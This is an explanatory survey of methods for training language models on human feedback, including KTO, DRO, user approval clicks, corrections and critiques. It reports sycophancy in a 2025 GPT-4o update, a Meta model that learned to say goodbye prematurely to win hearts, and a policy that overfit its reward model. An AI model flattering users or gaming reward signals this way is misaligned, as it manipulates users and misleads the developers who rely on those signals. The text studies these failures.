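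Converting the comparisons to scores worked best, with a correlation of 0.709. The model first compared every pair among 50 paintings to give each an Elo score, then compared each remaining painting with 10 of these. The two steps took about 31,000 judgements, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 4.5 million. The finished model scores one painting at a time, so it needs no comparisons in use.

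The two studies may differ because their labels came from different sources. Wang and colleagues' models learned from the labels of people who had followed detailed guidelines, while Qwen3-VL-8B learned only from its own judgements and was apparently better at ranking paintings than at rating them.

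## Approval labels and scores on single responses

Chatbot users usually see one response to each prompt, which they can rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most records in user logs therefore contain single responses, as Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Comparisons between responses generally come from paid annotators.

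Even a low rate of clicking can produce a lot of data. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had clicked once, OpenAI would have collected 500,000 approval labels a week. Within three weeks it would have had more labels than the 1.4 million comparisons Meta gathered for Llama 2.

RLHF can use approval labels with a small change to the reward model. If $\sigma(r)$ is the chance that a response gets a thumbs-up, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r)$ for a thumbs-up and $-\log(1-\sigma(r))$ for a thumbs-down. A response that 80% of users approve of should then get a reward of $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The loss doesn't require a second response for comparison, and the reinforcement-learning stage works as before.

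Training the policy directly is harder. Without a second response to cancel $Z(x)$, KTO and DRO each need another baseline.

### KTO's reference point

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses affect them more than equal gains. In the version Tversky and Kahneman fitted to experiments in 1992, the typical person gives a loss 2.25 times the weight of a gain of the same size.

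In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio of a response, $\rho=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The reference point, $z_0$, is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, which is the divergence from the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\big] & \text{for a good response}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))\big] & \text{for a bad response}\end{cases}$$

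where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of good and bad examples. Suppose response B to the egg question has a thumbs-down and a log-ratio of −1, $z_0$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the weights are 1. The loss is $1-\sigma(0.2)$, or 0.45, and training lowers it by making B less probable. Nobody needs to have seen response A.

Sampling new responses to measure $z_0$ would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the training batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt, so the egg question might be paired with a birthday poem. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. The correctly matched responses would give a worse estimate, because many of them are in the data for being especially good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is still biased.

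Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so a thumbs-up always pushes a response's probability up and a thumbs-down always pushes it down. The value of $z_0$ affects only the strength of the push, which is greatest when the log-ratio $\rho$ equals $z_0$ and weakens as $\rho$ moves away in either direction. If a good response has a log-ratio 50 below $z_0$, its weight is about 0.007, against a maximum of 0.25. DPO would give a weight of 0.99 to a pair it ranked wrongly by the same margin. Giving such examples little weight protects KTO from wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it may also keep KTO from learning from difficult examples with correct labels.

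KTO avoids calculating $Z(x)$. Richemond and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming the same $Z$ for every prompt in a batch. A thumbs-up therefore makes a response more probable even if the prompt is so easy that nearly every response gets one.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for a related problem, an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels across the whole dataset. If a share $p$ of users approve of a response, the upward push on its probability is proportional to $\lambda_D\,p$ and the downward push to $\lambda_U(1-p)$. With equal weights, the response becomes more probable if more than half of its labels are thumbs-up. But if 90% of all the labels in the dataset are thumbs-up, nearly every response would exceed that threshold. Giving thumbs-down examples nine times the weight raises the threshold to 90%, so only responses with above-average approval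 become more probable.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_D$ would be 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. The recommended range slightly favours gains over losses, the opposite of the loss aversion that prospect theory describes in people. However, the researchers suggest that bad examples may need more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic text.

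### Testing KTO against DPO

To compare the two methods on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split $n$ comparisons into $2n$ approval labels, marking every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. They call this assumption naive, since both responses in a pair may be good or both may be bad. They trained seven models from two families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with those that supervised fine-tuning would have used as examples.

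After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without it, KTO did significantly better than DPO on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Part of KTO's lead came from avoiding a problem with DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning, which tended to ramble and make up further turns of the conversation.

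In a separate test, the researchers took a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further on UltraFeedback. The benchmarks in the table cover general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BBH), questions in several languages (TydiQA) and conversation (AlpacaEval 2).

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 57.2 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
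| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with $z_0=0$ | 58.5 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |

KTO's lead in mathematics is large, but it did worse on TydiQA. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests the test used 200 questions. With that few questions, the four points that $z_0$ seems to add could be due to chance, though KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO probably isn't.

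These labels all began as comparisons, so KTO might have benefited from seeing both halves of each pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding good examples before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. KTO still did better than DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples, which left most bad responses without a partner and cut the total number of labels by 45%. Outperforming DPO at this size is easier than it sounds, because in the paper's earlier comparison, training on preferences gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

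They also kept only one response to each prompt. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, this removed 72% of the training data. With GPT-4 as judge, KTO's win rate was 65.2% on all the data and 63.1% on the reduced data, while DPO's was 60.0%. The 90% margins of error are nearly four points, so GPT-4's judgements don't clearly show a difference between the methods. Human judges did find a significant difference on the full data, with win rates of 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO over 214 comparisons each.

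The experiments show that KTO doesn't need both responses in a pair. However, each "bad" response was one that somebody had ranked below another, and a thumbs-down on a response that the user saw alone may mean something different. The experiments therefore don't show how well KTO learns from users' clicks.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO does well partly because it handles contradictory labels better. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best DPO policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model writes B 100 times as often as A, the trained policy will still write B more often than A. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing towards A without such a limit. This helps if the 40% are mistaken, but it favours the majority if they have different tastes, and the researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with many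 theories of fairness. They recommend KTO for approval labels and for noisy comparisons, and expect DPO to work better on comparisons with little noise or contradiction.

An even simpler method did well in the same experiments. The researchers gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one a reward of −1, then applied PPO's loss to these stored responses, without a reward model or new responses. This offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it was significantly worse. DPO itself brought little improvement on the four models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results for Pythia 12B and Llama 13B are better evidence that crude good-or-bad rewards can be enough. However, the method was sensitive to its settings.

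In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), Jindal, Sang and colleagues applied KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole response in steps instead of writing it token by token. They replaced $z_0$ with the batch's average estimated log-ratio. A judge model rated the trained version better than the original 65.9% of the time after training on one dataset and 62.3% after training on UltraFeedback. These results show that KTO works outside the original paper's experiments, but not that it works better than DPO. Good examples helped more than bad ones, which fits the weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

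### DRO's learned baseline

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) keeps the formula that DPO starts from and learns the missing term. In that formula, the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Richemond and colleagues call the second term $V(x)$ and train a separate network to predict it from the prompt, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\frac12\left(r-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

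Here $r$ is the recorded score, which could be a rating, or 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

The earlier example with two possible responses shows why $V(x)$ can replace the sum that is impossible to calculate. The reference model wrote A and B half the time each, their rewards were 0.2 and −0.1, and $\beta$ was 0.1. If $V(x)$ were 0, the loss for A would reach zero only at a log-ratio of 2, which would require a probability of 3.7. If $V(x)$ is 0.136, which is the value of $\beta\log Z(x)$, the required log-ratios are 0.64 for A and −2.36 for B. These give probabilities of 95% and 5%, which add up to one. Because probabilities must add up to one, training can find the right $V(x)$ without calculating the sum. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and this $V(x)$ are the only solution if the stored responses cover everything the reference model could write.

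$V(x)$ also corrects for easy prompts. At the start of training, when the log-ratios are zero, the best $V(x)$ is the average score of the stored responses to the prompt. If 90% of them have a thumbs-up, $V(x)$ is 0.9, so a thumbs-up is 0.1 above $V(x)$ and a thumbs-down is 0.9 below it.

In user logs, however, many prompts appear only once. A network that memorised the score for every prompt would reduce the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO therefore depends on $V(x)$ generalising from similar prompts.

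Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two versions of T5, an older family of language models. PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared the responses.

| Model size | DRO against fine-tuned model | KTO against fine-tuned model | DRO against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 78.9% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 81.5% | 78.2% | 57.5% |

DRO had an important advantage in the comparison because it learned from the scores themselves, while KTO learned only whether each score was above or below the batch average. KTO also did best with the largest of the three values of $\beta$ that the researchers tried, so a larger one might have improved it. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, which makes $V(x)$ easier to learn than it would be from users' clicks.

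A test of DRO's design gives some support to the criticism of KTO's shared reference point. Using a single value for the whole batch lowered DRO's win rate against the fine-tuned model from 76.6% to 72.1%. Richemond and colleagues caution that their study covers few tasks and small models, and that further work is needed to show the same gains on the largest models. DRO's lead over KTO was already smaller at 3 billion parameters.

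### What a click measures

Users rarely give approval labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied Love Reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a response. About 0.1% of responses received one. The researchers built a training set of a million responses, 100,000 of them with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 100 million responses to collect that many hearts.

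Every response that users did not mark with a heart was labelled as a negative example. Someone who found a response useful but closed the app without marking it produced the same label as someone who found it wrong.

Users who click are also not a random sample. Hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a conversation. A reward model trained on such data predicts whether somebody will click, which depends on mood and timing as well as the quality of the response. The purpose of a conversation also matters. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts Chatbot Arena users, who come to test models and often write odd or badly defined prompts, with WildChat users, who mostly want help with everyday tasks.

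Users may give a thumbs-down for many reasons, and some give one when a model correctly refuses a request. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals and that filtering the training data barely helped.

Users' follow-up messages contain more feedback than their clicks but have similar problems. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat. About 82% expressed no feedback and 17% were negative, such as those pointing out an error, leaving about 1% for praise. Some users complained about correct refusals of sensitive questions.

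People can also approve a response before they find out whether it worked. A reader may give response B a thumbs-up for its friendliness and only later find a hard yolk. People rarely go back to change their rating, so a response is rewarded for seeming good at the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

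The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

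This makes the thumbs data a plausible contributor, but doesn't establish that it was the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it couldn't tell from those results which change increased it. The post doesn't describe training a version of the update without the thumbs data, which would have been the most direct test.

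The evidence is clearer about why OpenAI missed the problem. Before the release, it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used the model. The results were positive, so OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A test based on approval is unlikely to reveal that a model trained on approval has learned to win it in the wrong way.

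### Training on users' reactions

In a more controlled experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of the reward for predicted hearts. All three also received rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

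| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the higher weight is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. This interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one user can send many.

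Training on hearts mainly changed the model's personality. Its responses became more cheerful but hardly changed in length, and the biggest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

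The three versions otherwise had the same training, so this is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o case that rewarding approval can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. But it concerns cheerfulness and premature goodbyes, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the model agreed more often with false beliefs.

The hearts were still informative. Across ten earlier models that had not trained on them, the average predicted chance of a heart had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave one. Among new users, a ten-point increase in the percentage of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot click more. Even a reward model that predicts approval well for ordinary responses can fail once training favors responses that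 exploit it.

Another group at Meta used such signals more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replied within ten minutes. The data remained noisy after extensive filtering, so annotators' comparisons stayed the main source of reward. The researchers used only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up, which helped select responses for supervised fine-tuning. They consider it an open question how to use user signals in reinforcement learning.

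Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in how much active users engaged. Nie and colleagues changed many things between versions, so these gains don't show how much the user signals contributed. Higher engagement also doesn't necessarily mean that users benefited.

Comparisons can cause similar trouble, as happened with the version that failed to increase engagement. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored this version's responses above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than for any successful version. The win rate was only 43.7% on internal test conversations, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9% after release. The researchers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

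## Written feedback: critiques, reasons and corrections

A thumbs-down on response B doesn't show whether the user disliked the boiling time, the cheerful opening or the length. A critique can show what is wrong and how to fix it: "Twelve minutes gives a hard yolk. The rest of B is fine." Numerical scores can also hide what needs fixing. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one response that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might get a reward of 0.8, although they need different improvements.

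Neither the RLHF objective nor the original DPO loss can use the text of a critique directly. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) points out that free text doesn't define a quantity that training can raise or lower by adjusting the model's weights. Developers could assign a number to each comment, but a comment like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score.

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders the ways around this problem by how much of the critique they keep. Some give the model the full text, while others reduce it to a single number.

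### Corrections as pairs

The simplest method pairs a corrected response with the original. If an annotator changes "twelve minutes" to "six minutes" in response B, the corrected version becomes the chosen response, and DPO can use the pair without changes.

Such a pair also keeps some of the detail that an ordinary comparison loses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the two versions of B are identical up to the word "twelve", so everything before that word cancels in the DPO loss. The update should therefore mostly affect the boiling time rather than the advice on peeling. However, training on such a pair risks likelihood displacement, which is common when two responses are very similar.

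Users of writing and coding assistants correct responses for their own purposes, so developers can collect these edits without paying annotators. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited text can be an example for supervised fine-tuning, or it can form a DPO pair with the original. The amount of editing is also a numerical penalty, which a model can learn to predict by minimizing squared error. Changing one of B's 34 words gives a penalty of about 0.03. Replacing "lovely" with "nice" would give the same penalty, so it measures the user's effort better than the importance of the mistake.

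Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries and emails. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, simulated a user who edited the responses to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer style. A thorough user applied all the preferences for a document, while a partial user applied only some of them each time. The table shows how much a thorough user had to edit the model's responses after training, relative to their length, so lower numbers are better.

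| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised, on edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating the edited text worked better when the edits were thorough, because the edited text was then close to what the user wanted. When the edits were partial, DPO did better than imitation on both tasks, as the researchers' theory had predicted. But when the edits were thorough, DPO alone made the summaries worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with the supervised loss, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output. Adding the supervised loss helped greatly with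 summaries but not with emails. Corrections fit DPO's format, but DPO alone may not be a reliable way to learn from them.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that training on pairs of original and rewritten responses improved Llama 3.1 8B more than training on ordinary comparisons did. However, only the models trained on these pairs had first received supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten responses, so part of the improvement may come from that extra step.

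### Training on a revision

An annotator can explain what is wrong with B and leave the rewriting to a language model. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used this idea to train GPT-3 in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. In the egg example, the model writes B and an annotator writes the critique about the yolk. A second model reads the prompt, B and the critique, and writes five revisions. The researchers then ask a model whether each revision uses the critique to improve on B, and keep the one with the highest probability of "yes".

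Finally, supervised fine-tuning trains the original model on the prompt and the chosen revision. This training example contains neither B nor the critique, so the model learns to write "six minutes" without first needing a critique.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested an earlier version of the method and reported roughly human-level summaries from only 100 pieces of feedback. In the larger 2023 study, the model fine-tuned using 100 critiques did worse than the model that had written the original summaries. Scheurer and colleagues think differences in the feedback may explain much of the gap. They wrote the 2022 feedback themselves and often described what the new summary should include, while the annotators they hired for the later study wrote more varied comments.

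A model fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts that had been revised using 5,000 critiques beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on human summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the differences could be due to chance. Using a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries from an existing model worked better than any of the fine-tuned models alone. When the reward model picked from summaries by the model trained on revisions, the win rate rose to 50.8%, so the critiques seem to have helped beyond what the comparisons provided.

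The researchers also checked whether the revisions used the critiques. The model fixed the most important fault 30.8% of the time when it revised a summary without seeing the critique, 49.6% when it saw the critique, and 57.4% when the researchers also selected the best of five revisions. Much of the improvement in quality came from asking for a second attempt, since people preferred the revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time without a critique and 63.9% of the time with one.

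### Asking for responses that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues keep the critique and use it as an input to the model. After the model writes a response and a critic comments on it, they put the comment before the prompt and train the model to predict the response. Given the critique about the hard yolk, followed by the egg question, the model learns to write B. This teaches it which responses go with which comments, rather than teaching it to make mistakes. When the model is in use, developers put a favourable comment, such as "Correct and clear", before the prompt.

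By Bayes' rule, the best model for this task writes each response with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y)$$

where $c$ is the comment and $P(c\mid x,y)$ is the chance that the critic would make it. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half of the time each, and the critic would say "Correct and clear" about A 80% of the time and about B 10% of the time. If the prompt includes this comment, the model writes A in $0.8/(0.8+0.1)$, or 89%, of cases.

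This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy with a $\beta$ of 1 and the logarithm of $P(c\mid x,y)$ as the reward. The method therefore has a reward in theory, but nobody has to calculate it. Training needs only one response per prompt and can use mixed or negative comments as well as praise.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with GPT-5-nano as the critic. Training on stored responses raised its average accuracy on five tests from 27.0% to 28.8%. In a second stage, the model responded to prompts that included favourable comments, GPT-5-nano commented on the new responses, and the model trained on those comments. Accuracy rose to 38.7%. GRPO, which used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%.

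The comment in the prompt strongly affected the trained model's accuracy on MATH500, which was 68.5% with a favourable comment and 17.1% with a very unfavourable one. Comments about conciseness made the responses shorter and shorter during the second stage, and training became unstable until the researchers removed those comments.

The experiment relied on some verification, scoring or filtering, although the paper presents the method as needing no verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering. For the first stage, the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect response to each problem. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to identify favourable comments. The experiment shows that the method can perform comparably to GRPO on mathematics, but a single score captures much of what matters in that task, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method makes better use of subtle feedback.

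### Reward models that write a critique first

In RLHF, the reward model can write a critique before it scores a response. For response B, it might write that the peeling advice is useful but that twelve minutes will set the yolk. It then gives a score, such as 2 out of 5, based on the prompt, the response and its own critique, and the policy receives only that score. Writing the critique lets the model work through the boiling time before it chooses a score, and developers can read the critique if the score looks wrong.

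Luo and colleagues object that this discards the critique, but their experiment suggests losing it may not matter much in mathematics. GPT-5-nano wrote its comments before giving each score, so GRPO in effect used a critique-writing reward model. GRPO did about as well as the method that kept the comments.

A poor critique can also mislead the reward model that wrote it. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 research in which critiques from general-purpose models helped reward models less than critiques from a model trained to write them. Training on human explanations doesn't always help either, and in *HelpSteer2-Preference* a judge model became less accurate when it learned to write an annotator's justification before choosing a winner.

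### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine revisions with reinforcement learning in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They assume critiques are available during training but not when people use the model, since users want a good response on the first attempt.

One way to train a model with critiques is to let it respond, show it a critique, let it try again and reward both attempts. The model can then get better at revising without improving its first attempts, and it could even increase its reward while ignoring the critiques completely. Song and colleagues therefore added two kinds of training that aim to improve the first attempt.

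In self-distillation, the model learns to give its revised response straight away. If $y_1$ is the second attempt, written after the critique, training changes its probability given only the original prompt. The size and direction of the change depend on

$$A=R(x,y_1)-\text{average reward of the first attempts}$$

where $R$ is the reward. Suppose the model makes four first attempts at the egg question and only one gives a correct time, so the average reward is 0.25. After the critiques, all four second attempts are correct and have a reward of 1. Each gets a weight of 0.75, and training makes them all more probable as first responses. A failed revision would get −0.25 and become less probable.

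GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the second attempts instead. That average is 1 here, so all four weights would be zero and the model would learn nothing from its successful revisions. This would happen often when critiques work well. If 95% of second attempts succeed and the model makes eight for each prompt, all eight succeed about two-thirds of the time.

The second attempts come from a model that has seen a critique, so the model may be unlikely to produce them without one. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the response's probability without the critique to its probability with it, but small differences in each token's probability build up over a long response. If the critique makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as probable. Ratios that vary this much make training unstable. Song and colleagues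 found that leaving out the correction worked better, although it makes the updates biased. Self-distillation also did better than training only on correct revisions, which teaches the model nothing from failed ones and is close to the method Scheurer and colleagues used.

The other method, feedback modelling, gives the model the extra task of predicting the critique. After writing B, the model trains on the critic's sentence about the hard yolk with the loss

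$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(c\mid x,y)$$

where $c$ is the critique and $y$ the response it concerns. The researchers add this loss, multiplied by a constant, to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. It helps most when success is rare. On one of the puzzles in the study, the untrained model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts, so a reward for success would provide almost no information at first. But every failed attempt can have a critique. The researchers prove a version of this argument for a simplified model early in training.

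They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows results for the first attempt, without any feedback. The first seven rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give creative writing scores from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems used for training.

| Test | No training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
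|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24, after DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| MATH500, after DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24, after DeepMath | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
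| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The new methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on two of the three puzzles. On Binary Matrix, GRPO with two attempts already reached 95%, which left little room for improvement. On MATH500, the new methods scored 2 to 6 points above the better GRPO result. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to less than one problem. The models tested on WritingBench were trained only on story writing, which may explain why they improved less there than on LitBench.

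To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the response was correct. Self-distillation then worked much worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, which is good evidence that the model learned from the critiques' content. But a model with about 30 times as many parameters wrote the critiques, and it could have passed on its own knowledge of how to solve the problems. None of the methods in the table trains directly on the larger model's solutions, so the results don't show whether critiques pass on that knowledge better than solutions would.

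A model trained to predict critiques can also criticise its own responses when no critic is available. In experiments, the model revised its responses in this way for up to five rounds. The revisions helped more when the model had been trained to predict critiques, but accuracy stopped rising after a few rounds.

### Improving the text instead of the model

Feedback Descent uses critiques without changing the model's weights. It keeps the best version of a text found so far and asks a language model to improve it, using all the feedback from earlier rounds. An evaluator then compares the new version with the current best, picks the better one and explains its choice. The winner becomes the current best, and the method stores the explanation whichever version wins.

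For the egg question, the first explanation might be that twelve minutes is too long, and the next might be that the response should mention the size of the egg. After a few rounds, the response should be better, but the model would be no better at answering a question about poached eggs. Developers can get a more general benefit by using the method to improve a prompt that the model uses for many tasks.

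Lee and colleagues tested such prompts on four tasks with each of two models. Their method scored higher than GEPA, an earlier way of improving prompts, in only four of the eight cases, although they claim in the abstract that it outperforms GEPA. With GPT-4.1 mini, it gained 6 points on a claim-checking task and lost nearly 9 on one about protecting private information. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 3 to 21 points. The researchers also used it to improve drawings and to design molecules, with a computer program estimating how well each molecule would bind to a protein.

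Song and colleagues ran Feedback Descent on their own tasks. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above GRPO, but only 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, slightly below the untrained model. Better instructions may help a model that can do a task but doesn't know what the judge wants, and may do little for a model that lacks the skill. Song and colleagues developed a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

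### Human critiques and edits in HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues collected human-written feedback on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries reviewed 81,642 responses to general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. They wrote two to ten sentences about each response, beginning with a fixed phrase to indicate whether it was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. They could check facts online but could not use language models. Annotators for scientific and programming tasks needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering.

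As in HelpSteer2, several annotators reviewed each pair of responses. For each response, the researchers kept the three critiques whose helpfulness judgements agreed most. One annotator might call response B partially helpful and explain that twelve minutes gives a hard yolk, while another might also suggest mentioning the size of the egg.

Different annotators then followed the critiques to produce 14,461 edited responses. They didn't edit responses that most annotators had called perfectly helpful or not helpful, because the first kind needed no changes and the second needed a complete rewrite. Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and changed what they disliked. These bad edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. The researchers had the tasks redone and paired the bad edits with the good ones.

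The researchers used the data to train one 70-billion-parameter model to write critiques and another to edit responses. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model copied about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critiques named clear faults. Although the project was built around written feedback, it needed comparisons to stop this copying. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to prefer good edits to bad edits and unchanged copies, and then used reinforcement learning.

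When a user asks for a response, one of the two models criticises the first draft and the other revises it. This raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8, and that of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a stronger model, from 85.0 to 87.0. The second gain is close to the margin of error.

The critiques did not always help. The researchers trained two editing models, one with critiques and one without, using only supervised fine-tuning. The model without critiques scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (67.4 against 64.4) but lower on Arena-Hard (84.5 against 86.4). They conclude that critiques help with difficult prompts but not easy ones, which is plausible, although the difference on Arena-Hard is small.

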